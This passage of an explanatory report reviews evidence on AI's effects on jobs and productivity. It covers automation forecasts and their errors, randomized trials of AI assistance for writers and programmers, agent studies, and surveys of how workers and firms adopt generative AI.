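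In a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, Handel examined employment in 27 occupations that had been described as vulnerable in widely read work on automation. Ten faced a threat mainly from newer AI and robots, including interpreters, fast-food workers and truck drivers. Their combined employment grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, twice as fast as employment overall. The other 17, such as cashiers, telemarketers and ticket agents, had already faced competition from older computer technology, and employment in them grew by only 2.7 percent.

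He also compared the feared losses with past declines. Losing 47 percent of jobs in twenty years means losing a little over 25 percent per decade. Between 1999 and 2018, about 15 percent of occupations shrank by at least 25 percent per decade. These were mostly small occupations, which together held only 9 percent of jobs in 1999.

Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, extended the comparison to 2023. He compared predictions of mass job loss with BLS's official projections of modest change and found that the data strongly supported BLS, with little sign of mass displacement or any break with earlier trends. In Europe, too, *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*, a study of 16 countries published in Economic Policy, found that occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment in the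 2010s.

The most recent test is less favourable to the sceptics, but it is also weaker evidence. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compared the risk scores with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. The comparison covers only 70 occupations, all from lists of those where Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot is most or least useful, and the pandemic disrupted many of them. The averages also give tiny occupations the same weight as large ones. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131 percent, and without that occupation the high-risk average would be a fall of 6 percent.

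| Occupation | Risk score in 2013 | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Models | 0.98 | +131% |
| Telephone operators | 0.97 | −17% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | −47% |
| Forklift and other industrial truck operators | 0.93 | +28% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | +5% |
| Management analysts | 0.13 | +26% |
| Journalists | 0.07 | −6% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | −16% |

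Frey and Osborne's forecast can't be fully judged until 2033, two decades after they made it. They also erred in the opposite direction by expecting creative work to resist automation for decades. They gave writers and editors risk scores of 0.04 and 0.06, but Broady and colleagues now list both among the occupations where AI is most useful, and roofers among those where it is least useful. Frey and Osborne look prescient on programming, though. They wrote in 2013 that software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable, and by early 2026 Spotify said that most of its developers no longer needed to write their own code.

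### Radiologists and truck drivers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, was very pessimistic about radiologists' job prospects over the next five to ten years. AI had become good at reading medical images, and a paper in a leading radiology journal warned that the specialty might disappear within a few years. But the number of American radiologists who mainly treated patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to figures in Handel's Bureau of Labor Statistics article, though their share of all physicians fell from about 4.4 to 4.3 percent. In 2025, a year before Hinton's ten-year period ended, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology.

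Hinton was largely right that software would match radiologists on many image-reading tests. But radiologists also do other diagnostic work, and an ageing population needs more scans.

Forecasts about truck drivers were too optimistic about self-driving technology. Five driverless cars completed a 132-mile desert course in 2005, and Frey and Osborne later put most transport workers in the first wave of automation. In 2019 Elon Musk said his company's cars would drive without supervision the following year, but they didn't. The number of heavy-truck drivers grew by 8.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, to just under 2 million. Some estimates of the jobs at risk were also too high because they counted about 3 million drivers, including delivery drivers. Only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and not all of those worked on the long highway routes that suit self-driving vehicles best.

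### Telephone operators and other jobs that disappeared

Automation did displace telephone operators. Connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national network. The economic historians James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched at different times and found that automation eliminated most of these jobs. Young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to work, because clerical and service jobs grew. Ten years later, however, the women who had been operators were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work.

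The number of telephone operators in the United States continued to fall, from 50,820 in 1999 to 5,160 in 2018, a drop of 90 percent. Over the same period, employment fell by 80 percent among word processors and typists, 71 percent among switchboard operators and 66 percent among data entry keyers.

Handel found 81 occupations that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs in those 19 years, a decline that pessimists had feared for half the workforce. These occupations together lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of all American jobs in 1999. Trade and offshoring caused some of the losses. Most of the rest came from older technologies, such as the personal computer, rather than from the AI and robots that dominated the debate.

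BLS underestimated several of these declines. It projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 3 percent from 2008 to 2018, but the number fell by 41 percent. It projected an 11 percent fall for telemarketers, whose number fell by 51 percent. BLS also made large errors in the other direction. It expected the number of warehouse and freight labourers to fall slightly, but it grew by 27.5 percent as online shopping expanded.

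The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink in 77 percent of cases between 2012 and 2022, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. It has been much worse at projecting the size of the changes. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimates that BLS has historically understated shifts in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, it projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 percent, but the number grew by 553 percent.

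According to Handel, staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) usually adjust a large occupation's share of an industry's workforce by no more than 10 percent over a decade, and by up to 20 or 30 percent for small occupations or newer trends. They consider changes of 50 percent only with great care. This caution works well for the whole economy, where errors partly cancel out. BLS projected growth of 7.8 percent for the 27 occupations on Handel's list combined, and the actual figure was 7.5 percent. But the same caution would probably make BLS slow to recognise a real break in the trend.

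### Productivity forecasts missed the boom and then the slowdown

In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists forecast productivity growth over the next ten years. In the mid-1990s the typical forecast was about 1.5 percent a year, close to the average for the previous two decades. Labour productivity then grew by about 3 percent a year until 2004. By the mid-2000s the typical forecast had risen to about 2.5 percent, just as growth was falling to about 1.6 percent.

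The earlier forecast of productivity growth was about 1.5 percentage points too low, and the later one was nearly one point too high. At the end of the boom, workers were producing roughly 15 percent more per hour than the earlier forecast implied. By 2012 they were producing about 7 percent less than the later one implied. The Congressional Budget Office also raised its official projections after the boom had begun and lowered them after it had ended.

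Specialists also found productivity growth hard to forecast. In 2002 Oliner and Sichel estimated that productivity could keep growing by 2 to 2.75 percent a year, which meant that much or all of the acceleration might last. Growth stayed fast for about two more years, then fell below 2 percent. Later revisions to the data, like those for the late 1990s, make forecasting harder still.

Forecasters in the 2010s overestimated how quickly new technology would raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote in 2014 that the economy was at an inflection point and that astonishing technologies would arrive over the next ten years. The technologies did arrive, but ITIF pointed out that productivity growth was weak from 2013 to 2022.

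### Why forecasts go wrong, and which ones people remember

All four American scares about automation came during or after a weak economy, and Handel thinks the most common mistake was to treat a temporary downturn as a lasting effect of technology. The productivity forecasters made a similar mistake when they projected the recent past forward. Both groups relied too heavily on a few years of data to forecast the next ten or twenty.

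Many forecasters of job losses also assumed that once a machine worked, it would be used everywhere. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that could make 350 hamburgers an hour and would supposedly pay for itself within a year. Some observers concluded that fast-food employment might fall by a quarter to a half by about 2030. Fast-food employment grew by almost 30 percent between 2008 and 2018, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected it to grow another 11 percent by 2029. BLS distinguishes three stages that such forecasts tend to merge: a technology becomes feasible, someone introduces it commercially, and its use spreads.

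Even a technology that spreads may replace only a small part of a job. Software can search legal documents, for example, but lawyers spend only about 4 percent of their billed hours reviewing them. Lower costs can also increase demand, and population growth adds customers. Technology experts may know little about the jobs they assess, and Coelli and Borland suggest that these experts also tend to overestimate the importance of their own field.

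The forecasts people remember are not a representative sample of those made. In 1987 the Hudson Institute, a think tank, used Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections to argue that even the least skilled jobs would soon demand much more reading, calculation and thought. The press covered this argument widely. Four years later Lawrence Mishel and Ruy Teixeira reanalysed the same projections and found only gradual change, but their work got far less attention. The BLS forecast for computer programmers was badly wrong, but newspapers had little reason to return to it because it had never made headlines.

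Forecasts that underestimated technology are also easy to forget. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine finding rules that could reproduce a driver's behaviour. A year later, the driverless cars finished their desert course. A computer also beat the world champion at the board game Go about a decade earlier than experts had expected. A success rate based only on famous failures would therefore be too low, and some forecasts listed as failures may not be failures. Handel's list of overoptimistic claims about AI includes a 2009 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, of roughly human-level AI around 2028. That forecast looks much less far-fetched in 2026 than it did when Handel made his list.

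## Experiments that measure how much language models speed up work

Researchers can now measure the effect of language models directly, by giving them to some workers and not to others, whereas Frey and Osborne had to ask experts which jobs machines might one day do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most of these studies find gains of 15 to 50 percent on the task tested. The gains tend to be smaller in realistic settings, and there is still little evidence on whole firms.

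### What random assignment secures

A firm that compares its AI users with its other workers will probably get a misleading estimate of AI's effect. The users may already have been better at their jobs, or may have turned to AI because they had a task that suited it. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI. Any other differences between the groups, such as in skill or motivation, are then due to luck, and a confidence interval shows how large an error that luck could plausibly have caused.

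The result of a randomized trial applies only to the people, tasks and model in the trial, and AI models often change faster than researchers can publish. When access to AI wasn't assigned at random, researchers compare adopters with similar people who adopted later or not at all. These quasi-experiments can cover tens of thousands of workers doing their ordinary jobs, but the groups may still differ in ways not recorded in the data.

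### The first wave of studies

The early studies tested chatbots and tools that complete a programmer's code. Better systems have since replaced them, but forecasts still depend on the studies' results. Acemoglu, for example, took the average saving per task in his 2024 growth estimate from the studies of writing and customer support.

The table lists five of the best-known studies. Its figures for writing, consulting and customer support come from the summary in Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps*. The largest coding study is Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*.

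| Study | Workers and task | AI tool | Average result | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang (2023) | 444 professionals, writing | ChatGPT | Time down by 0.83 standard deviations, quality up by 0.45 | Weaker performers |
| Peng and colleagues (2023) | Developers, one simple web server | GitHub Copilot | 56% faster | Less experienced developers |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) | 758 consultants, tasks within the AI's abilities | GPT-4 | 12% more tasks, 25% faster, quality up by over 40% | Weaker performers (43%, against 17% for stronger ones) |
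| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) | 5,172 customer-support agents | Assistant that suggests replies | 15% more problems solved per hour | Novices and less skilled agents (30–34%) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | Code completion | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. If completion times follow a bell curve, a saving of 0.83 standard deviations means a typical professional with ChatGPT finished sooner than about 80 percent of those without it.

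Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. Cui and colleagues combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company because each was noisy. Even the combined estimate has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. The customer-support result comes from a company's rollout of the tool, not from random assignment. Peng's task of writing a web server was also an easy test for AI, because the code probably resembled much of the model's training data, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

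The consultants also attempted a task that Dell'Acqua and colleagues had chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities. On that task, consultants who had AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because AI can do some tasks but not others that seem equally hard to a person.

In all five studies, AI helped weaker or less experienced workers most. Cruces and colleagues tested whether it also narrows the gap between people with different levels of education. In late 2025 they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from a fictional boss and several sources of information, and asked them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

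With AI, scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among more educated ones, which cut the gap between the groups by about three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. Those who had used it earlier did no worse than the others, so they hadn't just handed over the work and learned nothing. But the less educated AI users trailed the more educated ones by 0.20 on these questions, which suggests that AI had raised what they could produce with it more than what they could do alone.

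AI doesn't always help weaker performers most. A trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, which Cruces and colleagues also describe, found that AI business advice had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but that stronger performers gained and weaker ones lost.

### Do better models save more time?

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared 13 models in a single experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either with one of the models or without AI. They earned a fixed fee per task, so working faster raised their earnings per minute. AI increased earnings per minute by 81 percent, and expert graders also gave the work higher marks. Each year of progress in the models was associated with an 8 percent cut in the time per task.

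The 8 percent may overstate the benefit of newer models. To estimate the trend, Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the trend may therefore reflect the difference between having AI and not having it.

Newer models did better work on their own but didn't raise the quality of the work people did with them. On analytical tasks, people without AI scored an average of 3.5 out of 7, and people with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they used. The best models scored above 6 working alone, so people using the strongest models produced worse work than those models did by themselves. A firm that had such a model do the task alone might gain more from it than these trials suggest.

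The experiment also found much smaller gains on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings, including quality bonuses, by $0.34 a minute on these tasks and $1.58 on analytical ones. But participants had only a text chatbot, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can operate the software themselves.

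### Programmers in the laboratory and at work

The effect of AI on programmers' productivity seems to depend a great deal on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025. It put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation.

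The combined effect was 0.33, a moderate gain, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The company and open-source effects were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average effect was 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

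Only seven of the 14 studies took place in companies or open-source projects, too few to rule out a useful gain there. The combined estimate stayed stable as Maier and colleagues added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. That conclusion seems too strong, because many of the studies tested early tools and a running average responds slowly to new results.

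### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In early 2025 Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. Developers could use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks they completed. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

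Choosing the tasks in advance avoided a common problem. Many studies count pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. AI can raise that count without any gain in productivity if people simply split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues instead measured how long it took to finish each task:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

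Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. This estimate corrects for difficulty, because the tasks on which developers could use AI were by chance somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Without the correction, the ratio of average times gave a slowdown of 34 percent.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
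| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

The developers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, even after finishing the work. But they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their error was mainly about AI.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well. The models, meanwhile, had no access to information that nobody had written down.

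The study covered only sixteen people in an unusual setting, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to programmers in general. They said that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The finding about perception matters more for forecasting, because people who use AI every day may not know how much time it saves them.

### Why the follow-up failed

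METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

But METR concluded that these figures were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

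The missing people and tasks were probably those for which AI saved the most time, so the trial probably underestimated the gain. A developer who kept every 20-hour task of this kind out of the trial could be saving days of work while the trial data showed no gain.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers. Time had become harder to measure too, because some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent ran.

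METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its follow-up trial provided only very weak evidence of how much. The 19 percent slowdown found in the earlier trial is therefore a poor estimate for current tools. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same tasks, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for all their work or none of it.

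Self-reports are an easy alternative to trials, but the first trial found a 40-point gap between perceived and measured gains, which is a reason to distrust them. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR knew of no other study that had compared perceived and measured gains for the same people, so nobody knows whether the gap has narrowed.

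### Few trials have tested agents

Few randomised trials have tested agents that carry out whole tasks, and the most detailed one used a system from 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. In the treatment group, an AI agent handled standard enquiries from start to finish while a worker supervised and could take over.

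The agent's chats were 16.8 percent shorter on average than similar enquiries in the control group. Customers were no more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The results differed greatly between chats that the agent finished alone and those that a person had to take over. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled throughout.

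| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve, and a worker took over | 44% | +19% | No clear change |
| A worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer, and a worker took over | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |

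The agent could take only 5.8 percent of all chats, so making those chats 16.8 percent shorter would, by itself, shorten the average chat by only about 1 percent (0.058 × 16.8). The actual reduction was 3.2 percent, because workers also became slightly faster at the enquiries they still handled themselves, which needed human judgement. Customers also rated those chats slightly higher. Workers had less to do because of the agent, and they switched less often between conversations.

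Newer agents can do far more, and a much larger trial tested them in August 2026. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to work with no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one. About 5,000 of them were expected to attend.

The Stanford trial should better test whether stronger models help more and who benefits, because everyone attempts the same 14 programming tasks and hidden tests grade the code. But the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt, so the results will exclude some of the work where AI is most useful.

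In a much smaller industrial study, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers* (2026), engineers using an agent produced worse results than those working without AI. The agent users' inexperience with agents was a major factor. The gap in code quality narrowed on the second day, but most of the gap in how well the software worked remained.

The other recent evidence on agents comes from quasi-experiments. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using the agents Claude Code and Copilot CLI in January 2026. It used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to estimate what the adopters would have produced without the tools. Adopters completed 24 percent more pull requests than this estimate (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent), and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. Microsoft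 engineers already had other AI coding tools, so this gain is in addition to any from those.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false start date three months earlier and found no effect. That makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but it can't rule out that they started using agents just as they took on work that suited them. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools. They also acknowledge that counting completed pull requests doesn't measure the value they add.

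### From a faster task to a more productive firm

Even an accurately measured time saving on one task can overstate the gain to a firm. People use AI most where it helps most, and they do more of that work because it now takes less time. METR's May 2026 note on task substitution gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work but now completes four pull requests a day instead of 0.8.

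The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, which suggests a productivity gain of 200 percent. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, which suggests a gain of only 67 percent. If documents and pull requests are about equally important and neither can easily replace the other, the gain in value is 124 percent. Asking how long today's work would have taken without AI therefore overstates the gain. For the same reason, another METR note treats time savings estimated from records of agents' work as a rough upper limit on the gain in productivity.

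Trials with fixed tasks can miss work that people couldn't have attempted before. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the month they first used Claude Code, the developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages than they otherwise would have, compared with an earlier average of 0.9. Some may have adopted Claude Code because they were about to start a project in a new language, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase.

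If AI halves the time it takes to write a report but a manager spends an extra hour checking it, the firm saves less time than the writer does. Mistakes that nobody catches may also create more work for the firm after the trial has ended.

The largest obstacle may be the steps that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a team spends 40 hours on a new software feature, with 16 spent writing code and 24 spent deciding what to build and reviewing, testing and releasing the code.

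| | Writing code | Other steps | Total hours | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 16 | 24 | 40 | |
| AI doubles coding speed | 8 | 24 | 32 | 25% |
| AI doubles coding speed, but review takes 4 hours longer | 8 | 28 | 36 | 11% |
| AI writes the code instantly | 0 | 24 | 24 | 67% |

Doubling the speed of coding raises the team's output per hour by only a quarter. Even if the code took no time at all, output would rise by two-thirds, because the other 24 hours remain. In general, if a step takes up a share *s* of the time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the gain is

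1 / (1 − s + s/k) − 1.

Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. Developers who used code completion together with both interactive and autonomous agents produced about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits, or saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases, which are versions of software published for others to use.

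The same data imply that AI's output and human work are hard to substitute for each other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At zero, neither could replace the other, and at any value below one, unlimited code would still produce only a limited gain in finished software. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact figures are less certain than those from a good trial, and the count of releases doesn't show whether each one contained more or better software.

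Demirer and colleagues found a clear increase in new apps from mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't depend on finding customers.

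These bottlenecks could ease if AI takes over more of the reviewing and testing, or if firms reorganise those steps. Electric motors saved factories little until owners rearranged the machines around them. Most trials of AI last from under an hour to a few months, which gives firms little time to make similar changes.

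## Surveys of how much workers and firms use generative AI

In May 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only about 6 percent of all the hours Americans worked involved AI. About one US firm in five used AI of any kind. All three figures are called "AI adoption", but the first measures how many workers use AI, the second how much working time involves it, and the third how many firms have anyone using it. Economists rely on surveys for these figures because trials can't supply them.

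### Counting firms, workers and hours

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI in at least one business function from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. Allen (2026) found in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that firms' plans for AI use at the start of 2025 roughly matched their actual use by the end of that June.

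The main source on workers' use is the Real-Time Population Survey, which about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 answer online each quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* puts the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs at 31 percent in November 2024, 41 percent a year later and 45 percent in May 2026. The share had been 33 percent in August 2024, so a two-point change between surveys may be noise.

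The same survey gives a rough measure of the hours workers spend using AI. Respondents report how many days they used it in the last week and choose a range of minutes per day. Someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used AI on several of those days, for 15 to 60 minutes each time, could have spent between 1.3 percent of their work hours (two days of 15 minutes) and 10 percent (four days of an hour) using it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share at 6.3 percent of all work hours for spring 2026, up from 4.1 percent near the start of the series.

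| What it measures | Survey | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using any AI | Census Bureau | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Census Bureau | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Firms using any AI, weighted by number of employees | Atlanta Fed, executives | Nov 2025 | 78% |
| Firms using language models, weighted by number of employees | Atlanta Fed, executives | Nov 2025 | 54% |
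| Workers using generative AI for their job | Real-Time Population Survey | May 2026 | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the last week | Real-Time Population Survey | Spring 2026 | 39% |
| Workers who used it every day in the last week | Real-Time Population Survey | Nov 2025 | 12% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | Real-Time Population Survey | Spring 2026 | 6.3% |

### Why the totals differ

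Allen thinks the main reason is firm size. About 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. The 0.9 percent of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56 percent of workers and use AI the most. A count of firms therefore mostly reflects small businesses, while a survey of workers or an employment-weighted count mostly reflects large ones.

Firm size doesn't explain the whole gap. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's results by employment, the share using AI rises from 18 to 32 percent, still far below the 78 percent in the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. Part of the remaining gap arises because the Atlanta Fed shows executives a list of technologies that includes robotics and machine learning for data processing, so a firm can count as a user without having any generative AI.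 But even its figure for language models alone is 54 percent. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI, as Allen suggests. In the Census survey, about a tenth of respondents say they don't know whether their firm does.

Small changes in a survey's wording have large effects on its results. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to cover any business function, the reported share of manufacturers using AI rose from about 5 percent to 12 percent. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so treating the two series as continuous overstates the growth in AI use.

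The Census figures also seem to miss some use by employees. They show 32 percent of people working at firms that use AI, but another survey found that 41 percent of workers used it for their jobs in the same period. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same employers, but some workers probably use chatbots that their firm doesn't know about or doesn't think worth reporting. Similarly, 35 percent of British firms use AI, but 55 percent of employees there use it for work or education, according to a summary by the law firm CMS.

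Polls of workers differ less. Gallup found that 50 percent of US employees used AI in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the figure for generative AI was 43 percent at that time. Only 28 percent in Gallup's poll used AI at least a few times a week, so much of the difference between the two surveys may come from people who rarely use it.

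The Real-Time Population Survey draws on a commercial panel of paid survey-takers, who may be unusually comfortable with technology. Bick and his co-authors weight their sample to match official data on age, education, employment and occupation. In late 2024 they also asked their questions of a second online panel and found almost the same rate of use at work, 27.1 percent compared with 26.5 percent. Two online panels could share a bias, but a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address found similar use of ChatGPT. The level is still uncertain by several percentage points. The first version of the study put overall use in late 2024, at work or elsewhere, at 39 percent of adults, and the published version raised it to 45 percent.

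### Many occupations, few hours

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe current use as "widespread but shallow". They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. At least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half used it in only 40 percent. The share of workers using AI for a given task reached half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks and never exceeded 70 percent.

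Computer and information research scientists used generative AI the most, at 87 percent, and animal caretakers the least, at 5 percent. Exposure scores predicted some of these differences but missed others. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the same economists, 17 percent of medical secretaries used AI, though the scores predicted 61 percent, perhaps because they handle private records. Special education teachers used it about twice as much as predicted. In most occupations, some people use AI while others doing much the same work don't. Workers with at least six months' experience use it for more tasks, which suggests that people will find more uses for it as they learn, although enthusiasts may simply have started earlier.

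Records of chatbot conversations differ from surveys on which tasks people use AI for. Software that classifies the chats usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it tends to file them under generic activities. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist revising a paper are both counted as editing documents. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fall into that category, but official job descriptions assign the task to occupations with only 2.4 percent of workers. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from three AI companies, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. These weak correlations are a reason for caution about growth estimates that infer AI's reach from chat records, including those of Korinek and colleagues.

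Chat records measure how intensively people use AI more directly than surveys do. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the 10% of its business customers that use AI most generate 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical customers. Minutes of use will become a less accurate measure of this as agents spread. A programmer who spends five minutes instructing an agent that then works alone for three hours counts as having "actively used" AI for only five minutes.

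### The comparison with computers and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, modelled their questions on those the US government asked about computers in 1984. They counted the years since each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial internet in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

Two years after ChatGPT appeared, 27 percent of people used generative AI at work and 34 percent used it outside work. For computers, the shares after three years were 25 percent and 5 percent. The internet had reached about 20 percent of the population after two years, roughly half the overall share for generative AI. In newer data, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs three years after ChatGPT appeared, compared with the 25 percent who used computers at the same stage.

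The starting dates are debatable, and Bick and colleagues chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. Starting from 1977, when the Apple II went on sale, would make the adoption of computers look even slower. The comparison also has two larger gaps.

One difference is that in the early 1980s a firm had to expect a substantial benefit before it bought an employee an expensive computer. Someone who already has a computer and an internet connection can try a chatbot for free, so the decision to use one is much weaker evidence of its value. The low cost may well speed up adoption, but it also means that equal adoption rates don't imply equal benefits.

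The other is intensity of use. The 1984 survey didn't ask how long people used their computers, so it counted a secretary who typed on one all day the same as a manager who checked a spreadsheet once a week. Nobody can tell from these data whether AI after three years does more or less of the economy's work than computers did. Computers spread through offices early but did not contribute most to productivity until the late 1990s.

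### What executives in four countries report

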